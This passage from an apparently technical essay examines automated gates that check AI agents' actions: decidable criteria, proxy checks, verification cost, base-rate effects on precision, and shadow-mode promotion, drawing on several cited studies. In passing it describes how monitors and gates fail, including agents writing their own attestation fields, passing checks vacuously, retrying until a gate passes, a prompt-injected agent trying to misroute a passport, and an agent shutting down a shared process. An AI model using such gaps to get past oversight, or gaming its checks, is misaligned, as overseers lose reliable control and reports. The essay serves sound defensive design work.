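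The second stage therefore had to catch mistakes that the models share. In Rhodes's first attempt, one language model wrote the check that a predicate implied, and another served as a reference judge. The procedure ran both on sample cases and accepted the predicate as decidable if they agreed on every case. It accepted 43 of 173 predicates from the AI Act, and 79.1% of those 43 were decidable.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the judge had given the same verdict on every sample case for 16 of the 43 predicates, so agreeing with it showed little. Among the other 27 predicates, 66.7% were decidable, while picking at random from predicates with varying verdicts would have given 62.2%.

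The method failed because it measured how well a check reproduced the judge's verdicts. As Rhodes writes, "Agreement with an estimator cannot certify the absence of estimation." For example, if the judge regarded any disclosure containing the word "risk" as adequate, a check that searched for "risk" would always agree with the judge, but adequacy would be no more decidable than before. A reference judge of the same kind as the voting models is also likely to share their blind spots.

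His replacement asks no model for an opinion on whether the predicate is decidable. A model still writes the check, which reads named facts from a record of the agent's action and applies a fixed rule to them. The procedure accepts the check only if it passes four tests:

- It does more than hand the whole question back to the model that reads the record.
- It relies on fields that the agent cannot write.
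- Changing at least one of the facts changes the verdict.
- Rewording the record without changing its meaning leaves the verdict the same.

If a field is missing or the check crashes, the predicate goes to a judge.

A decidable criterion can still give the wrong answer if its facts are wrong, so a gate should take them from a source that the agent does not control, such as a server's own clock or a payment company's records. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so a check that read it would only confirm what the agent had written. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call this defect self-attestation in *Bounded Loops*, a framework that checks agents' work before accepting it as finished. They found three instances in their own software, including a record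 of which gate had run that took its answer from the gate itself. Schneider (2000) similarly required that a monitored program be unable to alter the monitor's state.

The four tests had modest results. Rhodes ran them on the 73 agent predicates, using 36 synthetic records of agent actions. The procedure accepted 20 predicates, of which 17 were decidable, a precision of 85.0%. Accepting every predicate would have given 67.1%, but with only 20 accepted, the 95% interval is roughly 64% to 95%, so the improvement could be due to chance. The precision was also barely higher than the unanimous vote's 82.9%, and the procedure assigned half as many predicates to code. It rejected five of the seven undecidable predicates that the vote had accepted. Rhodes had hoped the procedure would beat the vote's precision while automating about as much, and he reports that it did not.

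He also had the model read each record five times because he thought its answers would vary where judgment was involved, but they did not. For example, deciding whether the agent had given advice on restructuring a debt requires judgment, yet the model gave the same answer every time. None of the four tests can establish that a check covers its whole rule. One obligation contained three requirements, and the check that passed covered only one.

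The study has other limits. The agent's rules came from one company's credit agent, and only 24 of the 73 predicates counted as judgments. The rule set marked 20 of those 24 as needing both a fixed check and a judge. For the regulatory text, a language model assigned the labels that Rhodes treated as correct. He repeated the test on 53 whole FINRA rules that a person had sorted, and agreement was again low (kappas between 0.34 and 0.48). But this time all four models erred towards caution, so the finding that they err in opposite directions on regulation may hold only for rules that someone has broken into parts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and Rhodes did not test a leading reasoning model, though he later added a small one, which called 92% of the agent's judgment predicates decidable.

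A firm may not need a model to do this sorting. By Rhodes's own definition, decidability is a property of the criterion rather than the case, although he describes the decision as recurring with every action. A person can classify each rule once, before the agent starts work, and a compliance department can do this for a few thousand rules. His evidence is a good reason not to let an unsupervised model grant the power to block, but it is only weak evidence against a gate whose criterion a person has already examined.

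### When an exact check is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI models that write code, shows how an exact check can give wrong answers. It has 500 problems taken from real bug reports. A model reads a report and changes the code, and then a set of tests runs. The change succeeds only if every test passes, which a computer can determine without interpreting anything.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem was to add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests tried to import a function named "get_annotation", which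 the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the problem had not asked for.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because one of its models had often failed them, and flawed tests are a common reason for failing, so the audit does not show that most of the benchmark is faulty. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but anyone can look up the missing function name. The flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed every problem for flaws like these before it entered the benchmark.

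OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that they would pass an incomplete fix. Human reviewers found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, whereas a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

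The tests in both benchmarks run exactly as written, but some of their results are wrong because passing the tests is not the same as fixing the reported problem. When someone replaces a judgment criterion with a decidable one, the replacement is a *proxy*, and it can be wrong when the two criteria give different results. Some proxies are almost equivalent to the criterion they replace. Google's compiler check for the date-formatting mistake looks for the mistake itself, so a match is nearly always a bug.

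Other proxies are much looser. One requirement in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue of tasks is that an objective be measurable. The gate checks that the objective has a numeric target, a unit, and a deadline written as a year, month and day. It would pass "Raise goodwill by 40 units by 2027-03-01", although nobody knows how to measure a unit of goodwill. It would also reject "Halve customer complaints by the end of March", which any manager could measure. Other gates in the catalogue treat prose as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words, and a privacy policy as complete if it contains six required phrases.

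Bhardwaj and colleagues admit that such replacements are not always faithful. They argue that someone should make the judgment once, when writing the criterion, so that others can inspect it. If a model judged every case afresh, there would be no criterion to inspect. This is a good argument for proxies, provided that somebody inspects them. The same team found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. One gate meant to catch invented legal citations missed some because it searched only for citations that resembled the real ones on its list. Another, which checked that a company's books balanced, approved an empty ledger.

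### If the gravest harms turn on judgment

No fixed procedure can recognise many of the worst harms. It takes judgment to decide whether a message manipulates a vulnerable person or a disclosure misleads investors. If automated gates may block only on decidable criteria, they could stop badly formatted commits but let fraud through.

One reply is to let a decidable proxy do the blocking and leave the judgment to a person. In the case of the old branches, the server could refuse to delete any remote branch that contains commits found nowhere else, a condition it can check exactly. The user would still have to say whether they meant the remote branches. This gate would stop the dangerous deletion without relying on a guess about anyone's intentions. It would also stop some deletions that the user did want, because its policy is stricter in Schneider's sense. The example therefore does not show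 that a gate needs a judgment criterion, although it seemed to at first. Similarly, a gate could hold back a broker's recommendation until a disclosure of conflicts is on file, while a compliance officer decides whether the disclosures are adequate.

Settling the criterion from facts works only if some proxy comes reasonably close to the harm. A manipulative message may use the same words as a kind one, so a filter strict enough to block most manipulation would also block much ordinary conversation.

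Referring doubtful actions to a person works only if someone can respond in time. An agent may run overnight or take hundreds of actions an hour. If the system holds an action for review and nobody reviews it, the system has in effect blocked the action based on a judgment rather than on facts.

Human review also requires a way to choose which actions the person sees. A person who is sent every action will soon stop reading closely, as Anthropic reports of its coding agent's users. If a model chooses, its judgment determines which actions escape review. Rhodes makes this point about schemes that send only the hard cases to a better judge, since they need a way to recognise those cases.

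Finally, people can learn to satisfy a proxy. A dishonest firm can include all six required phrases in its privacy policy and still mislead its customers. The gate may even help the firm if a busy reviewer takes the pass as a sign that the policy is sound.

Where no proxy is close enough, no person can act in time, and the harm would be grave and permanent, requiring a decidable criterion would mean letting the harm happen. A model's judgment may then be the best gate available, despite its faults. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if an action must pass both a fixed check and a model judge, the combination cannot let through more harmful actions than the fixed check alone, however bad the judge is. If someone tricks the judge into approving everything, the fixed check still works as before. But the judge can also block harmless actions, and the proof sets no limit on how many. Decidability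 cannot be the reason to trust this kind of gate's blocks, so the case for it has to rest on how often the judge is right.

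## Cheap verification: the cost of running a check and of confirming its verdict

The second of the three conditions covers both running a check and confirming its verdict, and these burdens usually fall on different people. The gate's operator pays to run the check on every action. When the gate blocks an action, the person it stops, or a reviewer, has to spend time finding out whether the block is right. A team that looks only at its computing bill will overlook this time, which is often the larger burden.

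The Chinese technology company Tencent uses a static analyser called BkCheck as a gate during code review. BkCheck is fast because it scans source code without compiling it, but confirming its alarms is slow. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 433 of its alarms about three common kinds of bug in the company's advertising software, of which 328 were false. Developers took 10 to 20 minutes on average to examine an alarm, so dismissing the false ones would have taken between 55 and 109 hours. This excludes the time of a second reviewer, who checks every alarm that the first has called false.

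A check can also be slow to run but produce a verdict that is quick to confirm. A fuzzer, which feeds a program random inputs until it crashes, may run for days before it finds anything. But once it finds an input that causes a crash, anyone can confirm the result in seconds by running the program on that input.

### Evidence that a person can check

Suppose a program calculates the average value of a customer's orders and crashes if there are none. A static analyser might report that line 40 may divide by zero. To confirm this, a developer has to trace every route to line 40 and work out whether the number of orders can be zero there. Many alarms turn out to be false because, as Du and colleagues explain, analysers also check routes that the program can never take. A test that runs the calculation on an empty list of orders would reveal the same bug, and the developer could confirm it by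 rerunning the test and watching the program crash.

The test's result is easy to confirm because it comes with the rule the program broke, the facts that show the violation, and a way to rerun the check. A server that protects old branches could do the same when it refuses a deletion. Its message could include the rule that nobody may delete a remote branch containing commits found nowhere else, a list of the three commits concerned, and the command that finds them. The user could check this in a minute. They might also see that the commits are worthless, in which case the server has applied its rule correctly but still blocked a harmless deletion.

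Some algorithms provide this kind of evidence with every answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) calls them *certifying algorithms* and the evidence a *witness*. For example, a program that reports that 1,000,001 is not prime could give the factors 101 and 9,901. Finding the factors takes some searching, but anyone can check them by multiplying, without trusting the program.

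A risk score alone gives the user nothing to check. If a system blocks a deletion because its risk is 0.87, a second run may produce the same score, which shows only that the system is consistent. Its operator could look at many past actions with that score and see whether about 87% were harmful. If they were, that would be a good reason to trust the scores in general, but the user still wouldn't know whether this block is a mistake.

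Explaining the score may not help much either. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments in which an AI advised people on a decision, and argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Of the 29 tasks it lists, the explanation allowed this in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did better when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence. Most of the unhelpful explanations showed which features had influenced the AI, for instance by highlighting words. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results when they did so.

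*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments on the effect of effort, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On harder mazes, which took more work to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when given explanations. The effect was larger when the explanations were easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones paid more. Code review differs greatly from solving mazes, but a developer deciding whether to question a block faces a similar choice. If checking takes twenty minutes, many will either accept the block or try to bypass it.

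### Proofs supplied with the action

A failing test is evidence for a block. A gate can also require whoever wants to act to provide evidence for allowing the action. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) developed this idea for programs from untrusted sources.

An operating system's kernel is the central part that has access to all of a computer's memory. Some tasks run faster if applications can install their own code in the kernel, but faulty or malicious code could then damage anything. The kernel could check every memory access as the code runs, but this would slow the code down. With proof-carrying code, the kernel's designers instead publish a safety policy, and the programmer supplies a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof once, before the code runs.

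Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of a table in which each application has an entry made up of a tag and a piece of data. An application may read its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. To turn this policy into something a programmer can prove, a fixed procedure works backwards through the code and builds a condition for each instruction. If instruction $i$ copies the contents of address $a$ into a register $r$, one of the processor's small internal stores, the condition is

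$$VC_i = \mathrm{rd}(a) \wedge VC_{i+1}[r \leftarrow \mathrm{sel}(m, a)]$$

$\mathrm{rd}(a)$ means that the code may read address $a$, and $\mathrm{sel}(m, a)$ is the value stored there in memory $m$. The instruction is safe if the code may read the address and the remaining instructions are safe once $r$ holds that value. An instruction that writes to memory has a similar condition, which requires that the code be allowed to write to the address. The programmer can prove this condition if the code tests the tag first and writes only when the tag is not zero, but no valid proof exists if the code writes without testing the tag.

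The kernel works out the condition to be proved from the code it receives, so it will not accept a proof about some other program. If someone alters the code on the way, either the proof becomes invalid or the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. They generated the proofs automatically for these filters, which contained no loops, but describe generating proofs as the method's main practical difficulty.

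The kernel's owner needs to trust the program that checks proofs, but doesn't need to trust the programmer. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* points out that a bug in the checker can be a security hole, so the checker should be small and readable. According to Necula, a simple checker for his proofs takes only a couple of pages of code.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros including fees, requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. To book a room or send a document, the agent must attach a proof that the action complies with the contract. If a malicious email leads the agent to try to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists,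 so the gate blocks the action without having to detect the deception.

This loosens the requirement that a fixed procedure be able to decide whether an action meets a gate's criterion. Although no program can tell for every script whether it will finish, a program can check a proof that a particular script will. A gate that checks proofs can therefore enforce a precise rule even when no general method can decide whether an action obeys it.

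The disadvantage is that the gate also refuses safe actions when the agent can't find a proof. These false blocks are hard to recognise because anyone can confirm that the proof was missing or invalid, but this does not show that the action would have broken the contract. Fok and Weld's mazes have the same asymmetry, since a path that goes through a wall is plainly wrong but does not prove that the maze has no exit. A proof makes it easy to confirm that the gate was right to allow an action, and a failing test does the same for a correct block.

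Ciliberto and colleagues have not measured how often agents would fail to find a proof in time, or what resources the search would need. They recommend that any evaluation count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that refused everything would otherwise look perfect. They also note that the contract may be wrong. For example, it might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every action could have a valid proof even though the trip was useless. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes compact cryptographic proofs for selected agent actions. These would have the same limitation, since they establish only that an action meets its formal specification.

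### How much a reviewer needs to spend

Most of what a code reviewer looks for has no formal specification, so the reviewer can't check it by proof. Reviewing a change may still take less work than writing it, because the programmer has to find a change that works, while the reviewer needs to find only one thing wrong with it.

Trębacz and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by varying the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) their AI reviewer could use on each change. They tested it on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, and counted how many the new reviewer found at each token limit.

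OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of the known severe problems with a small fraction of the tokens the code-writing model had used. Using more tokens mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. As the token limit was lowered, however, the share of problems it found fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. This is a concern for a low-compute gate on coding agents, because all the code it examines will come from a model. The writer and reviewer were also the same underlying model, so the reviewer may miss the same problems as the writer.

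The test set contained only known problems. If a reviewer with a larger budget found a new one, the experiment had no way to check whether the finding was correct. An AI reviewer had originally found the known problems, so they may be of a kind that AI reviewers find easily. The result is reasonable evidence that a low-budget review can find many such problems again, but it is little evidence about problems that every reviewer has missed.

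The experiment also measured only the cost of running the reviewer. A developer still has to read each finding and decide whether it is right, which is harder on a low budget because the reviewer raises more false alarms.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Checking actions in two stages can save money without passing those false alarms on to people. A cheap filter examines every action, and a more expensive check examines only those the filter flags. The gate blocks an action if both stages flag it.

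Suppose that agents at a company take 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The filter costs 0.1 cents per action and flags 1,000 of them, including 90 of the harmful ones. The second stage costs 10 cents per action. It upholds the flag on 81 of the 90 harmful actions and on 10 of the 910 harmless ones. All these numbers are invented. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of actions that the filter flags, the average cost per action is

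$$C = c_1 + f c_2 = 0.1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.1 \text{ cents}$$

Running the expensive check on every action would cost 10 cents per action. Running it only on actions flagged by a filter lowers the average to 1.1 cents, including the filter. Most of that still goes to the expensive check, so making the filter free would save less than a tenth of the total, while halving the share of actions it flags would save nearly half.

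The cost of confirming blocks changes the comparison much more. Suppose someone examines every block, which takes ten minutes and costs $5:

| Per day | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 | 81 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 19 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 910 | 10 |
| Cost of running the checks | $10 | $110 |
| Cost of confirming the blocks | $5,000 | $455 |

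Adding the second stage costs $100 and saves $4,545 of people's time. But it also nearly doubles the misses. If the filter misses a share $m_1$ of harmful actions, and the second stage releases a share $r$ of the harmful ones it sees, the overall share missed is

$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)r = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.19$$

Since $(1 - m_1)r$ can't be negative, the second stage can't reduce the misses below the number the filter let through, and even a perfect second stage would leave the same 10. The reverse holds when both checks must approve an action, as in the arrangement Bhardwaj and colleagues analysed.

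The filter should therefore flag too many actions rather than too few, since the second stage can correct a false alarm but doesn't check actions the filter lets through. Anthropic set up its coding agent's gate this way. The second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% in a small set of real cases.

At Tencent, Du and colleagues tested language models for filtering out BkCheck's false alarms. Depending on the method, examining an alarm took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds and cost $0.0011 to $0.12, whereas a developer would need at least ten minutes. The best method, which combined a model with further static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. The dataset contained only alarms that BkCheck had raised, so the results don't account for bugs it missed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that coding agents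 used to filter security alarms may discard real vulnerabilities along with false alarms.

To find the harmful actions the filter misses, someone has to look at the actions it passed. In the invented example, running the expensive check on a random 1% of them would cost $9 a day. But with 10 harmful actions among 9,000, this sampling would find a harmful action roughly every eleven days.

### Are cheap checks too shallow?

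Requiring checks to be quick and easy to run may lead designers to choose shallow ones, such as a search for six required phrases in a privacy policy. An agent that can run such a check without limit can also keep adjusting its work until it passes, without making the work any better. Trębacz and colleagues look for a related risk, that models are learning to avoid their own checks, by comparing how often their reviewer finds problems in code written by models and by people. They have seen no sign of this so far, but they acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure it directly.

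The usual reply, which OpenAI also makes, is that people skip burdensome checks, and a thorough check that nobody runs catches nothing. The maze experiments support this, but they concern the effort of confirming an answer. A gate runs automatically, so the main burdens of running it are the delay and the money it costs. The acceptable delay depends on the action. A ten-minute check would be intolerable before every command an agent issues, but hardly anyone would notice it before a monthly software release.

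A thorough check can also produce verdicts that are easy to confirm. The fuzzer may search for days, and a programmer may need just as long to prove that some code is safe, but both produce a result that a simple program can check quickly. So there is a stronger case for making verdicts easy to confirm than for making checks easy to run. If an action is rare and could do great harm, a gate that takes a lot of time or computation to run may be worth having, provided that the people it stops can find out why.

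A check may be wrong even when it is easy to run and its verdict is easy to confirm. The gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues examined were fixed programs that anyone could run again. Some had a defect the team calls *vacuity*, which means that the gate passes when the thing it is supposed to check is absent. For example, if a gate requires that a report contain no invented citations, an agent could pass by deleting the report, and running the gate again would produce the same result.

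After repairing its gates, the team tested them on work it had damaged in 209 ways, each of which should have caused a failure. The gates caught every one, but the team had used the same damaged work to guide the repairs. When it tried new kinds of damage without changing the gates, they accepted 23.3% of the damaged work.

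## Measured low error rates: which rate, on what sample, and how low

The gates that Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired did much worse on new kinds of damage than on the damage that had guided the repairs. A claim of a low error rate therefore means little unless it specifies which errors were counted and on which actions. This is why the third condition requires low error rates measured on actions like those the check will govern.

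### Rare harm and false blocks

Suppose that a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A gate catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The numbers are invented:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 90 | 999 (false blocks) |
| Gate lets through | 10 (misses) | 98,901 |

The gate classifies 98,991 actions correctly, so its accuracy is 99.0%. But only 90 of its 1,089 blocks are correct, a precision of about 8%. Accuracy is misleading here because nearly every action is harmless, so a gate that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate.

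Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful. If the base rate is $\pi$, the gate catches a share $r$ of harmful actions, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If half of all actions were harmful, the same gate would have a precision of 98.9%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that recognised every trace would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong. A gate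 with the same error rates would hold up legitimate work, because nobody can ignore it.

Tests of such checks often hide the problem because they contain far more attacks than ordinary work does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that detects misbehaving agents, including agents that follow an attacker's instructions hidden in something they read. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

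They then tested several detectors themselves. One scored a random attacked session above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. About half the test sessions were attacks, so its precision, the share of flagged sessions that were attacks, was about 80%. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every real one.

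The false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless session. This detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A team that tests a gate only on routine commands will therefore probably measure higher precision than its users get.

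### False blocks over a long task

An agent may need a hundred actions to fix one bug. If each harmless action has a 1% chance of a false block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block during the task is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Cutting the rate to 0.1% per action reduces this to about 10%, but a task of 1,000 actions would bring it back to 63%.

Errors are often not independent. If a gate wrongly classifies one project's deployment script as unsafe, it will probably block that script every time, so some tasks will have many false blocks and others none. At a given error rate, this clustering reduces the share of tasks with at least one false block. In an extreme case, the gate might block every action in 1% of tasks and nothing in the rest, so that 1% could never finish. A team should therefore also count how many harmless tasks had a false block,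 rather than rely on the formula.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a gate blocks none of $n$ harmless actions, its true false-positive rate may still be above zero. For a true rate $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

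*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact form of this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Applied to a gate, the bound means that a team needs about 3,000 trials without a false block to claim a false-positive rate under 0.1%. If one false block occurs, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total.

A published claim of a low error rate can rest on a small sample. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for AI agents, reports a false-positive rate of 0% because the system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, at which a task of 100 actions would almost certainly meet a false block. Under the strictest settings, the system blocked 18 of the 50. A classifier caused 14 of those false blocks. Because it was trained on text from attacks, it mistook ordinary actions,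 such as writing a file, for attacks.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the actions the gate will examine. Running one command 3,000 times is little better than running it once. Trials that a team used to correct its check don't count either, since the team has already removed the errors they revealed. Somebody also has to look for the errors. When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for them was. Similarly, a gate may draw no complaints because the people it stopped found it easier to give up.

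A confidence interval doesn't account for differences between the test sample and other data. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that read the full text of each session, and it flagged none of 825 harmless ones. Using a slightly stricter bound than $3/n$, they put its false-positive rate at no more than 0.4%. That bound applied only to more sessions from the same generator, whose templates the detector had learned to recognise. On sessions from a second benchmark, the detector ranked attacks no better than chance, and at its original threshold it flagged nothing.

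False-alarm rates can vary almost as much for checks that need no training. The study also tested AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. With the same model and decision rule, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in the other.

### Small samples of harmful actions

Harmful actions are usually so rare that a team has only a few dozen to test with. Suppose a gate catches 18 of 20, or 90%. The simplest textbook formula gives a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the confidence interval extends to 103%. If the gate caught all 20, the formula would give 100% with no margin.

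The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. If the gate catches a share $\hat p$ of $n$ harmful actions, the interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, and pulls harder when the sample is small. For 18 out of 20, it gives an interval from 70% to 97%, so the gate may be missing three harmful actions in ten. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

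### Shadow mode and promotion

A team can measure how a check performs on real actions before letting it block any by running it in *shadow mode*, where the system records the check's decisions but doesn't enforce them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for requests to AI models, where new limits start in this mode. Users and administrators can see how close they are to a limit, but the gateway blocks nothing. If an administrator enforced a new limit immediately, it would count past usage and could block people at once.

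Several designs move a check from shadow mode to blocking in stages, a process called *promotion*. In *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), reviewers first examine cases where the check's verdicts differ from existing practice. The system then enforces rules only for types of action the team understands well, and later extends them to other types. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) also starts with limited enforcement, and keeps the old policy in force if the new one fails its tests.

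Shadow mode makes false positives much easier to measure than misses. To calculate the false positive rate in the invented case, reviewers would examine the 1,089 flagged actions, find the 999 mistakes, and divide by the number of harmless actions, which is close to the total. The 10 misses are among the 98,911 actions that the check passed, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would probably contain none. Teams therefore stage harmful actions to estimate how many a check catches, though staged actions may be easier to catch than real ones.

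Someone also has to decide when the check is ready. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026), which describes an access-control system with a permissive mode that lets violations through, leaves that decision to the administrator. The person deciding has often built the check and wants it to succeed. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to limit this bias by writing the rules for promotion before reading the shadow data. Wu's check was an observer that reads the daily output of an AI agent system and looks for errors disguised as plausible content. Promotion would let its verdicts lower a quality score and alert a person, but not block anything. The rules required that no systematic false positive remain unfixed, that days without a finding cost almost nothing, and that the observer either make at least one confirmed catch or raise no alarms.

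On its first run on live output, the observer wrongly flagged a repeated star rating as filler text. About ten sources used the same rating field, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the error, and the observer then raised no alarms for 26 days. Wu promoted it after it met the conditions, and it again raised no alarms on the 12 days he recorded. He reports its precision as undefined because a percentage can't be calculated from zero correct alarms out of zero.

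If each day counts as one trial, 26 quiet days are compatible with a false alarm on up to 11% of days. An observer that detected nothing would also produce 26 quiet days. In Wu's offline tests, the observer's fixed rules caught all six examples of known errors but none of the four new kinds. His promotion rules guard well against a noisy check, but they could promote a useless one. It would be safer to also require some evidence that a gate blocks correctly, using staged actions if no real cases occur.

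### A completion checker and a misuse detector

Two reports describe checks that would have performed badly if they had blocked every action they flagged.

Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, studied a system in which AI agents claim that they have finished a task and a verifier decides whether to accept the claim. They ran a second checker in shadow mode on 2,044 samples. Its results look very different depending on which samples are in the denominator:

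| Measure | Result | What the denominator contains |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1,526 of 1,548 (98.58%) | Samples with a comparable final outcome |
| False successes | 0 of 1,526 | Samples the checker called safe |
| Precision of blocks | 2 of 518 (0.39%) | Samples the checker would have blocked |

The number 1,526 counts agreements in the first row and all the samples the checker called safe in the second. Only 2 of the checker's 518 blocked verdicts were right, so Nguyen and Tran kept it advisory despite the 98.58%. It flagged both cases that deserved a block, but they rightly decline to treat two out of two as an estimate of how many it would catch. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 34% to 100%.

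The 0.39% may also be misleading. If "agreement" means that the checker's verdict matched the final outcome, the checker was wrong on only 22 of the 1,548 samples. At most 24 of its 518 blocked verdicts (22 wrong and 2 right) could then come from those samples. The rest would concern samples with no comparable outcome, so most of the 516 supposed mistakes would be verdicts that nobody confirmed. Keeping the checker advisory would still be right, since a team needs evidence that blocks are correct before it enforces them.

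Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 sessions that its detector for dangerous agent activity had flagged. The detector looks mainly for people who use agents for hacking or other unauthorised access. Reviewers confirmed dangerous activity in 21 sessions and judged it possible in 2 more. They could not classify another 26 without more context. The remaining 561 were authorised engineering or security work, such as checking permissions or troubleshooting, that resembled an attack.

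The precision was 3.4% counting only confirmed cases and 8.0% if every unresolved case turns out to be real. Snowflake warns that these results do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The company doesn't report how many sessions the detector left unflagged, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate or a miss rate from this review.

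In a separate post, Snowflake says that it now examines about 18,000 internal agent sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. Almost all the sessions are presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.2%. As in the invented case, precision could still be low. In a trial on about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. In the one case that proved real, an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. Three AI models also reviewed every session, including those the detector had passed, and referred their disagreements to people. That is a sensible way to look for misses, but Snowflake does not say how many this review found.

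### What spoils a measurement after launch

Once a gate starts blocking actions, evidence about its mistakes is harder to get. In shadow mode, a suspicious deletion still runs, and colleagues either complain about lost work or they don't. If the gate blocks the deletion, nobody learns what would have happened. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down, because they never find out whether those applicants would have repaid.

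Reviewers can judge a random sample of the blocked actions without knowing the gate's verdict, as Nguyen and Tran recommend. This blinded review takes skilled people's time, and some cases will remain unresolved, as 26 did at Snowflake. A team can also let a small random share of blocked actions through and observe the results. In the invented case, releasing 1% of the blocks would let through about 11 actions, of which about one would be harmful. This may be acceptable for a spam filter, but a gate that protects a customer database could do this only if the action ran on a disposable copy.

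People and agents also adapt to a gate, for example by trying variations until one passes. If a gate catches 90% of attempts and its errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass. Fewer blocks could therefore mean that people are attempting less harm or that they are hiding it better.

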